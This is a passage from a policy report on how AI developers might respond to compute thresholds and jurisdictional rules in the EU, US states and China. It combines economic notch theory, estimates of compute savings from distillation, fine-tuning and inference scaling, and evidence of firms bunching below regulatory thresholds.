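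The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would remove that reason. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment. The regulator could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing them. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency halts would take effect almost immediately. During those 18 months, a developer could bring forward a release or an internal project that the rules might delay.

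Binding federal export controls restrict who may obtain advanced chips, but they do not require American developers to test their models.

### China: services to the public

China's main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

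Whether the rules apply therefore depends on the audience, regardless of where the model was trained, as in the EU. Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. Article 22 counts companies that offer a service through an API as providers, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by replacing a chatbot with an API that the public can use.

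China requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, while the American state laws target only a handful of developers. A company that builds an app on a model already on file usually goes through a simpler registration.

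A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003, sets out what the assessment involves. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When reviewers check a sample of 1,000 answers by hand, at least 90% must be acceptable. The 31 listed risks include subversion, discrimination and infringement of personal rights. Most concern what a model tells its users, whereas the American laws are about mass casualties and loss of control. A Chinese developer that releases a model only abroad therefore avoids a rule that is largely about content, and foreign users may not miss its protection.

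The Interim Measures regulate services and do not mention publishing a model's weights for download. A developer that only posts weights online can therefore argue that it provides no service, though a company that runs those weights for the Chinese public clearly does. Under TC260-003, service providers that build on another company's model should use one that is already on file. This makes an unfiled model hard to use in a public Chinese product, wherever it was trained, which puts some pressure on the developer to file.

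The rules are also unclear for sales to businesses. The Interim Measures do not apply to a bank that uses a model only for its own staff, because it is not serving the public. They do apply if the bank puts the same model into a customer app. Since January 2023, China's rules on deep synthesis, its legal term for AI-generated or altered media, have also covered companies that supply the technology behind such services, so selling through an intermediary does not remove every duty.

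No binding Chinese rule uses a compute threshold. Neither the Interim Measures nor the rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025, include one. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening safety supervision, but it sets no compute threshold and does not require developers to get approval before publishing weights.

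In March 2024 a group of Chinese legal scholars published a draft AI law that would impose stricter duties on "critical AI", including general-purpose models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. The draft sets no specific thresholds and has no legal force. Under the binding rules, a Chinese developer has no legal reason to train a smaller model, and it can reduce its obligations most by not offering the model to the mainland public.

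### The three systems side by side

| | Trigger | Release channels covered | Main activity left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | First offer on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP or after designation | Weights, API, apps and restricted access; internal use only in some cases | Internal use outside Europe of models never offered there |
| California | More than 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | All, including internal use; access for evaluation does not count as release | Capable models below 10^26 FLOP, including distilled ones |
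| New York (from January 2027) | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California | Same as California, plus models kept entirely out of the state |
| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | Apps and public APIs; publication of weights not mentioned | Internal use, research and services offered only abroad |

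## Economic theory: when a threshold or a border changes a developer's choice

Under California's SB 53, a developer that trains a model with exactly 10^26 FLOP has no duties, and one that uses slightly more has several. The cost of complying therefore jumps at a single point instead of rising gradually with the size of the training run. Economists call a jump in the level of a cost a notch and a change in its slope a kink (Kleven, 2016, *Bunching*).

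The standard example of a threshold effect is a tax. Kleven and Waseem's *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012) studied Pakistan's income tax, which had notches, cutoffs above which a higher rate applied to a person's whole income. Suppose the rate rises from 5% to 10% at 100,000 rupees. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, but someone who earns 104,000 keeps only 93,600. Nobody who understood the rule would choose to earn 104,000, so theory predicts a cluster of people at the cutoff and a gap just above it. A kink, where the higher rate applies only to income above the cutoff, gives people a much weaker reason to stop there.

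Taxpayers respond less than the theory predicts. About 90% of the wage earners who could have taken home more money by earning less did not do so, often because they had not noticed or understood the tax rule. An AI company with lawyers is less likely to overlook a threshold.

### When stopping short pays

A developer whose preferred run exceeds the compute threshold, T, gains by cutting the run to T only if the value it would lose is smaller than C, the cost of complying with the rule.

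Suppose, using invented figures, that each tenfold rise in compute is worth $200 million to a developer after compute costs, and that compliance costs $20 million. Cutting a run from x to the threshold T then loses the developer $200 million × log10(x/T), where log10(x/T) is the number of tenfold steps between T and x. This loss equals the compliance cost when x is 10^0.1, or about 1.26, times T.

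If the threshold T is 10^26 FLOP, a developer that wanted to use 1.2 × 10^26 would lose about $16 million by stopping at the threshold. That is about $4 million less than compliance would cost, so it would stop. A developer that wanted to use 1.5 × 10^26 would lose $35 million by stopping, so it would cross the threshold and pay for compliance.

The cutoff depends heavily on C and on the value of a tenfold rise in compute. The table gives the largest preferred run, as a multiple of T, for which a developer does better by stopping short of T.

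| Value of a tenfold rise in compute | C = $5 million | C = $20 million | C = $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1.26 | 2.5 | 100 |
| $200 million | 1.06 | 1.26 | 3.2 |
| $1 billion | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.26 |

A rule's effect on a developer's choice depends only on the ratio of the rule's cost to the amount the developer has at stake. A $100 million rule has the same effect on a developer with $1 billion at stake as a $20 million rule has on one with $200 million at stake. Small companies and cheap models are therefore the most likely to stay below a threshold.

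Both amounts are hard to estimate. C includes staff, tests, audits and the earnings lost to any delay in release. If a model earns $10 million a day, a two-day delay costs $20 million, as much as everything else in the example. Extra compute is worth less when a developer can make a model more capable by other means, so stopping short of the threshold is profitable over a wider range.

The cutoff of 1.26 times the threshold assumes that the developer wanted to use all the chips it had, so every cut hurts. A developer might instead have chosen the size beyond which more compute was no longer worth its cost. The last part of such a run adds little value beyond the cost of its chips and electricity, so the developer loses little by cutting it. If the $200 million is the value before compute costs, and those costs rise in proportion to the run, the cutoff rises to about 2.15 times the threshold.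 Larch, the invented company that planned a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP when the threshold was 10^26, would cross the threshold under the first assumption and stop just short of it under the second.

### Developers far above the threshold

The companies with the strongest models want training runs far larger than any legal threshold, which weakens their incentive to shrink a run to avoid regulation. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut it by a factor of 50 to escape the EU's systemic-risk category. In the illustrative example, it would lose about $340 million to save $20 million.

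The objection is sound for flagship models, but weaker for the smaller models that the same companies sell and for companies only now approaching a threshold. Even for these, theory predicts few cases. Suppose each generation of a company's models uses five times the compute of the last. Its first run above the threshold will use between one and five times T, and the zone up to 1.26 T covers only about a seventh of that range on a logarithmic scale.

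A threshold can also affect firms far above it. Finland charged firms a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher once their annual capital depreciation passed €50,500. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, estimate that the rule cut the number of firms above the threshold by about 18%, and that the shortfall extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the threshold.

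Missed growth accumulates over time. If 10% of small firms become large each year and 10% of large firms become small, half of all firms are large in the long run. If a rule deters half of the small firms that would have grown, only 5% of small firms become large each year, and the long-run share of large firms falls to a third. By then, many of the missing large firms would have been far above the threshold.

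This mechanism probably matters less for compute thresholds, because it depends on firms staying near a threshold for years, and a developer whose training runs grow fivefold can pass one in a single step. It fits the $500 million revenue test in California and New York better, though few companies would turn away much revenue to save $20 million.

### Models of openness and safety rules

Some recent formal models treat other kinds of rule similarly. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, score an AI model's openness from 0 to 1. The regulator chooses the score, θ, at which a model counts as open, and a developer whose model scores below θ pays a regulatory cost, p. Opening a model reduces the developer's revenue and adds documentation and release work, but it improves the developer's reputation and passes hosting costs to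 users.

The developer meets the definition only if the penalty p is greater than the openness threshold θ times the net cost of full openness. If that net cost is $100 million and θ is 0.4, p must exceed $40 million. If lawmakers raise θ to 0.8, p must exceed $80 million. A developer that complies opens its model exactly as far as θ, and one that faces both a high θ and a high p may withdraw from the market. Developers of stronger models give up more by opening them, so a penalty that persuades the developer of a weak model to open it may leave a strong model closed.

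In the EU, p is the cost a developer avoids through the open-source exemption, and it is small or zero for large developers. Qiu and colleagues' model largely omits safety risks, so it cannot show whether a shift towards open weights would be harmful.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) considers a legal minimum for safety when one company builds a general model and a second adapts it, normally adding some safety of its own. If the minimum is slightly below the level the two would have reached anyway, the first company can earn more when both do only what the rule requires. The product is then less safe than it would be without the rule. This is compliance rather than arbitrage, but companies move toward the legal line in much the same way.

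Regulators are also limited in what they can enforce, because developers know much more about their own models. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) derives a mathematical condition that determines whether regulators can enforce a requirement despite this disadvantage while preserving the market.

### Moving production or giving up a market

A border can also create a jump in cost, but a developer avoids it by moving rather than by training a smaller model. How easily a developer can move depends on what triggers the rule.

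Suppose Country A requires tests that cost $20 million for every large model trained there. Setting up in Country B costs $50 million once, and each training run there costs $5 million more than in Country A. Moving saves $15 million per model, so the developer recovers the setup cost with the fourth model. A developer that trains a large model every few years would probably stay.

If Country A's rule instead covers every model sold there, a developer can avoid the rule only by giving up its customers there. It will do that only if those customers bring in less than $20 million in profit, so a developer that earns $300 million there stays and one that earns $10 million leaves.

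United Nations University warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move development to countries with fewer restrictions. That is plausible where rules depend on where a model is trained, but the main EU and Chinese rules don't depend on that.

Governments may still compete to host training. The host country gets investment and jobs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the harm may occur in a different country from the one where developers built the system. A government that bears only part of the harm has a reason to set weaker rules than it otherwise would. When several governments weaken their rules in response to one another, economists call the result a race to the bottom.

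### The Brussels effect

Rules tied to sale can spread beyond the market they cover. The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the idea of the Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper than running two versions of a product. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, two of her conditions for this effect are that companies cannot easily move their business away from the EU and cannot cheaply separate their European supply from the rest.

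In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) break a company's decision into two steps, the first of which is deciding whether the European market is worth the cost of compliance. They estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the global AI market, enough to keep most multinational companies there.

If Larch stays in the European market, it must decide whether to sell the European version elsewhere too. Suppose maintaining a second version would cost $15 million. If Larch sold the European version everywhere, it would lose $8 million in sales to customers who dislike the changes and spend $2 million more on running costs, so a single version would be $5 million cheaper. If the European rules made the product so much less attractive abroad that Larch lost $40 million in sales, it would keep two versions.

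A developer is more likely to follow a rule everywhere if the rule takes effect early in development. If a rule governs what goes into pre-training, following it in only some jurisdictions could require training two separate models, so a developer would probably comply everywhere. A rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is a machine affects only the finished product, so the developer can show the notice only to users in Europe.

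The effect therefore fails if the European market is too small, officials do not enforce the rule, a second version costs little to make, customers elsewhere clearly prefer the version without the changes, or another country's rules conflict with the EU's. Data protection law shows both outcomes. Siegmann and Anderljung cite research that found that 58% of popular websites gave Americans the EU's rights to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. Facebook, by contrast, changed its terms so that the EU law would not cover users outside the EU.

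AI developers can treat Europe differently at especially low cost by releasing the same model there later. They need no second version, and they earn money elsewhere while they finish the European paperwork. This weakens the Brussels effect for any rule that mainly takes time to comply with.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Brussels effect likely for parts of the AI Act, including some requirements on general-purpose models if developers had to meet them in pre-training. They wrote two years before the Act became law and expected the EU to be stricter than the United States. California and New York have since gone further than the EU on internal use, so no single set of rules is now the strictest on every point.

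### Arbitrage against fragmentation

Lancieri and colleagues doubt that Europe's AI rules will become the global standard. They expect governments to treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy and to resist foreign rules. Their full article, *AI regulation* (2025), argues that governments must therefore choose between two risks.

If governments tolerate differences between their laws, companies can exploit them. A government can respond by extending its laws to conduct abroad, or by requiring the use of domestic models, data and computing infrastructure. Either response closes gaps, but companies then have to build a separate product for each country or leave some countries. They lose economies of scale, the savings from spreading the cost of one model over many customers, and people in those countries may lose access to the best models.

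Clubs of countries with similar interests can reduce both risks. Suppose three countries each bring a developer $10 million in profit, and complying with each country's separate rules costs $12 million. The developer leaves all three. If the countries adopt a common rule that costs $12 million in total, it stays, because together they bring in $30 million. The club also leaves companies fewer places to move. Merger control is a partial precedent. Competition authorities brought their reviews closer together because a single country could block a large international merger.

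Clubs are hard to form, however, and the authors expect a strong pull towards isolation. The merger precedent is weakening as governments put industrial policy first. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* describes how countries are already building blocs through chip export controls, infrastructure partnerships and bans on foreign platforms. These measures give governments control over technology but do not create common safety rules. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) adds that the major powers disagree on whether global harmonisation is desirable.

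Closing regulatory gaps isn't always in a government's interest. In the game-theoretic model in *AI regulatory strategies for digital sovereignty* (Papyshev and Chan, 2026), strict EU rules make sense only if they burden foreign companies more than local ones and the foreign technological lead is significant but not overwhelming. With a larger lead, Europe would lose too much by driving the foreign companies away. The model concerns market share rather than safety, so a government mainly concerned with preventing accidents might reasonably choose strict rules anyway.

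### What the records should show

If compute thresholds change developers' choices, models should cluster just below each threshold. The clustering should be strongest among smaller companies and cheaper models, and it should move if lawmakers move the threshold. In the EU, it should also have grown since fines became possible in August 2026. A smooth spread of models across the threshold would be evidence against the theory, provided compute were known for enough models to detect clustering.

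A flagship model held just under a threshold would be more surprising. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute is worth $200 million to a developer. If it wanted to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP but stopped at 10^26 to avoid a rule, it would give up about $140 million, so complying with the rule would have to cost at least that much. A shortage of chips or money would be a likelier explanation.

Theory predicts that developers will respond to rules on training by moving training to another jurisdiction, and to rules on sale by changing release dates and product ranges. Delays and withdrawals should be most common in markets where a developer earns little. If companies moved training abroad after a rule on sale but kept selling in the same market, the rule would still apply to them, so escaping it could not be the reason for the move.

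## Technical experiments: how capable a model can be below a compute threshold

The more closely a model's capability tracks its training compute, the more capability a developer gives up by staying below a compute threshold. Several techniques weaken this relationship.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes and comparing them. Loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, falls smoothly as training compute rises. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a rule from the 2022 experiments behind the Chinchilla model. Loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so each doubling of compute cuts loss by about 10%.

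The links from loss to danger are looser. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on tasks such as coding, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They still defend using it because a developer can estimate its compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or methods. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. They estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26.

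They would use a threshold only as a first filter. A company that crosses it should have to notify the government and test the model, and the safeguards the company needs should depend on the test results.

### A first filter or a poor proxy

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that current thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Two models can have the same FLOP count even if only one has had safety training. Small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and the average score of the best small models on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% between 2022 and 2024.

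That evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares numbers of weights, not training compute. Training compute depends on the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text, so an 8-billion-weight model trained on about 22 times as much text as Falcon would use just as much compute.

Hooker's objection about measurement is harder to answer. Some models have many specialised parts but use only a few for each request. Hooker recommends counting the compute used to train every part, because performance depends on all of them. What to count is less clear when a product combines several separately trained models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the AI company whose research lab Hooker led, adds that thresholds may encourage developers to game the count instead of reducing risk.

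Critics and defenders of compute thresholds cite the same estimate that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Hooker concludes that measuring training compute misses much of the risk. Heim and Koessler reply that the same improvements help large models too, sometimes more, so a small model is unlikely to overtake one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They think regulators could add a safety margin of about a factor of ten. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

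This reply works better for the EU's rules, which define the systemic-risk category by comparison with the most advanced models, than for California's and New York's, which are concerned with mass casualties. A model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous when a stronger model exists.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds by comparing the consequences of error. It argues that if a rule requires only registration, a company covered by mistake just does some unnecessary paperwork, and that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well. This is persuasive for harmless models above the threshold, but it doesn't address dangerous models below it, which are the ones that matter for arbitrage.

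### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pistillo and Villalobos reanalysed earlier experiments to estimate how much compute four kinds of technique can save, and proposed ways for regulators to count each kind. They wrote while Executive Order 14110 was still in force.

Their fine-tuning data cover three families of language models. In each, fine-tuning used less than a tenth of the original compute and raised test scores, most on narrow tasks. It rarely added general abilities, so they did not want regulators to track every small adjustment. At the end of 2024, one public library held more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone.

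To separate adjustment from disguised retraining, they asked how much extra compute produces an improvement too large to be chance. Loss varied by about 1% in the Chinchilla data, so they required a 2% fall. Under the scaling rule above, that takes 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%. Fine-tuning would count as retraining only if it used more than 15% extra compute in total, whether all at once or in instalments.

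Suppose Larch, the invented company from earlier sections, fine-tunes its own 9 × 10^24 FLOP model with another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU adds the two and gets 1.02 × 10^25, which is over its threshold. Under the 15% rule, the fine-tuning compute would not count because it is only 13% of the original, and the model would stay below the threshold.

The 15% figure is the smallest improvement researchers could detect, which may be far from the smallest that matters for safety. It also comes from data on pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

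Heim and Koessler went further and recommended counting only pre-training compute. In 2024 fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and many companies repeated it on the same model, so measuring it seemed burdensome and of little benefit. Reinforcement learning has since weakened that case. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning successor, o3. Their pre-training losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Counting pre-training compute alone would probably have treated the two models much alike.

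The pattern extends beyond one company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pre-trained models predicted text equally well. The reasoning models' capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

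The EU and the two American states already count compute used for reinforcement learning, which now looks like the better choice. But a count of operations doesn't measure the capability they produce. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the extra training that teaches a model to reason at length can use very little compute and still bring large gains. A developer might therefore make its model much stronger while the total it accurately reports barely changes.

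### Learning from a stronger model

Model reuse means building a new model with the help of an existing one. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Two related techniques come from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, the student first learns from the teacher's demonstrations but may later surpass it. In reincarnation, developers train a new agent from the results of earlier ones instead of starting from scratch.

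The savings that Pistillo and Villalobos collected vary widely:

- In one set of experiments, the best distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute.
- Orca, a model with 13 billion weights that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- MiniMA, distilled from a Llama 2 model, used 50 times less compute than its teacher.
- A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.
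- Reincarnation saved 10 to 15 times the compute when the aim was to match an earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 times when the aim was to surpass it.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce compute by up to about ten times. The figure is rough because some of the underlying results concern the student's size or number of training steps rather than its compute. A student with a tenth of its teacher's compute may also be noticeably weaker than the teacher.

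They propose two ways of counting distilled models. The first covers the student whenever its teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. The second lowers the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute saved. At a tenfold saving, the EU threshold for these models would fall from 10^25 to 10^24, and the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.

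Suppose Larch trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP by having it learn from a stronger model. That is less than a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If this cuts the compute needed tenfold, a developer starting from scratch would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the same result, and counting the model at that figure puts it above the threshold. Lowering the threshold tenfold to 10^24 FLOP and leaving the model's count at 3 × 10^24 also puts it above.

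Whether Larch is covered depends on the tenfold figure. A 60% saving means a factor of only 2.5, so Larch would count as 7.5 × 10^24 and stay below the threshold, as it would with any factor under about 3.3. A regulator that applied the maximum factor to every model would cover many weak students, and one that measured the saving for each model would need an experiment each time. The first rule avoids this problem because it depends only on how much compute the teacher took, but officials must know about teachers that stay inside the company.

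Under EU rules, a student model's compute total includes the compute its teacher used to generate synthetic training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the American law firm Fenwick, notes that a student model below 10^25 FLOP may still be placed in the systemic-risk category on other grounds.

### Growing a smaller model into a larger one

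In model expansion, a developer adds untrained weights to an existing model and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained.

In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos reviewed, expansion saved between 20% and 76% of training compute. The method that saved 76% on an image classifier saved 39% on BERT, an early language model from Google, and 60% on a small GPT-style model. Other methods saved about 22% to 52%. These models are tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the savings would hold at 10^25 FLOP.

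A cumulative count deals with the simplest problem, in which the original training and the expansion each stay below the threshold but together exceed it. It does not correct for the compute saved by expanding a model, so Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the thresholds for expanded models, to 5 × 10^24 in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or cut them to a fifth if regulators want to allow for the largest saving. Cutting them to a fifth seems excessive, because it would mean treating every expanded model as if it had gained as much as the image classifier.

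### Spending more on each answer

A developer can also make a model perform better after training by using more compute each time it answers. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning first, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, performance usually stops improving. Mathematics and coding are exceptions because it is often easy to check which of many answers is right. In those fields, using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

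One proposal is to convert the extra inference compute into equivalent training compute and add it to the count. Suppose a model was trained with 10^24 FLOP and normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request. If the developer raised that a thousandfold, to 10^14, the model would count as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, even though its weights had not changed.

Under the proposal, the threshold would depend on how someone uses the model as well as on how its developer trained it, a difficulty that *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) identifies. A company that publishes weights cannot know how much compute users will spend on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that for mathematics and coding, officials would have to monitor hundreds of models trained with as little as 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP. A regulator could more realistically count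 the compute used at the highest setting that the developer offers customers.

Cost limits the problem for mass-market products. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, using a thousand times more inference raises that to a dollar, and few companies could serve millions of people at that price. Cost is much less of an obstacle to someone who needs only a handful of answers, which might be enough for the worst misuse. Gains from extra inference can also plateau. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* expresses doubt that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times more inference without substantial further research.

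*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that no existing threshold covers inference, but still considers training compute a useful first screen. Its position is close to Heim and Koessler's, but it makes a narrower claim about what the screen can catch.

The table applies these estimates to a model that Larch trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each row assumes that Larch used only that technique.

| Technique | Assumed effect | Counts as (FLOP) | Above the EU line? |
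|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 20% more compute | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Model expansion | 20% saving | 3.75 × 10^24 | No |
| Model expansion | 76% saving | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Distillation | 60% saving | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Distillation | Tenfold saving | 3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Heavier inference | Worth 100 times the training compute | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |

The estimates in these rows cannot simply be multiplied together, because the reanalysis estimates each technique separately and a distilled model may already have much of what longer reasoning would add.

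### How quickly the same capability gets cheaper

Ordinary progress has a similar effect without any special technique. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient.

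If the two gains multiply, the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 44 by the end of the study period, or a little under half each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 would take about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later, and 10^24 after about three and a half years. But the largest runs in the study used only 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so these projections extrapolate far beyond the data.

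Newer results at larger scale suggest that a single developer can move faster. The American company Magic, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), describes a model that predicted unseen text as well as the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less training compute. Magic then trained a model with ten times more compute, at roughly 10^24 FLOP and $4 million, that outperformed every open base model it tested. That run used about a fifth of DeepSeek's compute and was far below the EU threshold. The comparison measures text prediction before fine-tuning, so it does not show how the finished products would compare on dangerous tasks.

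The leading companies' figures are harder to interpret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The data do not show how much of the acceleration came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A pseudonymous forum user, gw (2026), suggests instead in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated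 improvements at once. If gw is right, the jump is weak evidence of how fast a fixed threshold will become outdated.

Loss is an incomplete guide to a model's capability. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures only the pre-trained model and leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

### Limits of the evidence

Pistillo and Villalobos took their estimates from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes, and they call for studies that measure the compute savings directly. Most of the experiments tested whether a model built with less compute could match another on a particular test. Regulators need to know whether it is equally dangerous, and a student model that matches its teacher on a language benchmark may fall well short of it in chemistry or hacking.

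Heim and Koessler raise a more basic objection to this kind of accounting. Converting savings into "effective compute", the amount older methods would have needed for the same result, requires agreement on which result to measure. Companies can game a benchmark, and nobody knows a model's score before training. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use effective compute for now. Adjusting the count for every technique would lose the simplicity that made compute attractive, but without adjustment the count misses real gains. The proposal to cover a student model because of its teacher's compute is the easiest to reconcile with their objection, since it uses two raw totals and no conversion factor.

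Every count of training compute depends on records, and Hooker warns that regulators may be unable to trace training done by many participants on their own hardware.

None of the experiments shows that a company used these techniques to avoid a rule. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, observes that smaller companies and Chinese developers short of chips already have strong reasons to save compute, and that a legal threshold only adds another. Heim and Koessler likewise regard better algorithms as natural progress rather than circumvention. Larch would probably distil its flagship into a smaller model even in a country with no AI law, because the smaller one costs less to run.

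## Data on clustering below legal thresholds, in other industries and in AI

Outsiders can't tell whether a single developer trained a smaller model to save money or to avoid a rule. Data on many developers are easier to interpret, because saving money gives developers no reason to stop just below the same threshold.

### Measuring a cluster

Researchers first count cases by size, such as firms by number of employees. They then estimate what the counts would have been without the rule, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the cases. The gap between the actual counts and the curve near the legal threshold measures the response to the rule. Suppose a rule applies to firms with 50 or more employees, and the curve predicts 100 firms with 49 employees and 96 with 50, but the actual counts are 160 and 55. The excess of 60 firms at 49 and the shortage of 41 at 50 suggest that firms are stopping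 at 49.

The curve is essential because firm sizes tend to follow a power law, in which each doubling of size cuts the number of firms by the same proportion. So more firms would fall just below any threshold than just above it, even without a law. Researchers can also check for clusters where none should exist, such as in the years before the law or at a round number with no legal meaning.

### French firms with 49 employees

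French firms with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and send the Labour Ministry monthly details of their employment contracts, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines the effect of these rules on firm size, using tax records from 1995 to 2007 that cover about 2.2 million firms a year. Its main estimates are for manufacturers.

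The excess of firms begins at about 46 employees and peaks at 49. The number of firms then drops sharply at 50, and the smooth pattern resumes only at about 59, at a lower level than before. American data have no such bulge. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% stayed at 49 for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

Garicano and colleagues calculated from the shape of the distribution that the rules cost firms above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. This figure depends on an assumption about how quickly firms become less efficient as they grow, and other plausible assumptions give figures from 0.7% to 5.9%. They put the cost to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, largely because French wages cannot fall enough to offset the burden, so unemployment rises. The cost would be 1.3% if wages were fully flexible.

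Of that 1.3%, output lost because firms are the wrong size accounts for only 0.02% of GDP, and the rest is what firms spend on complying. A conspicuous cluster is therefore good evidence that firms respond to a rule, but a poor guide to how much damage the response does. The estimates leave out benefits that don't appear in wages, such as fewer accidents.

### American banks near $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed annual stress tests and other duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and further requirements above $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) uses about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks between 2001 and 2019. For every 100 banks with assets of $9–10 billion, there were 109 with $10–11 billion before the act and 42 afterwards.

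The checks support the view that the law caused the clustering. Neither threshold had a cluster before the act, and there was none at $20 billion or $40 billion afterwards. When Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, the clusters shrank. The estimated cost of crossing $10 billion fell by about half, and the estimated cost of crossing $50 billion fell almost to zero.

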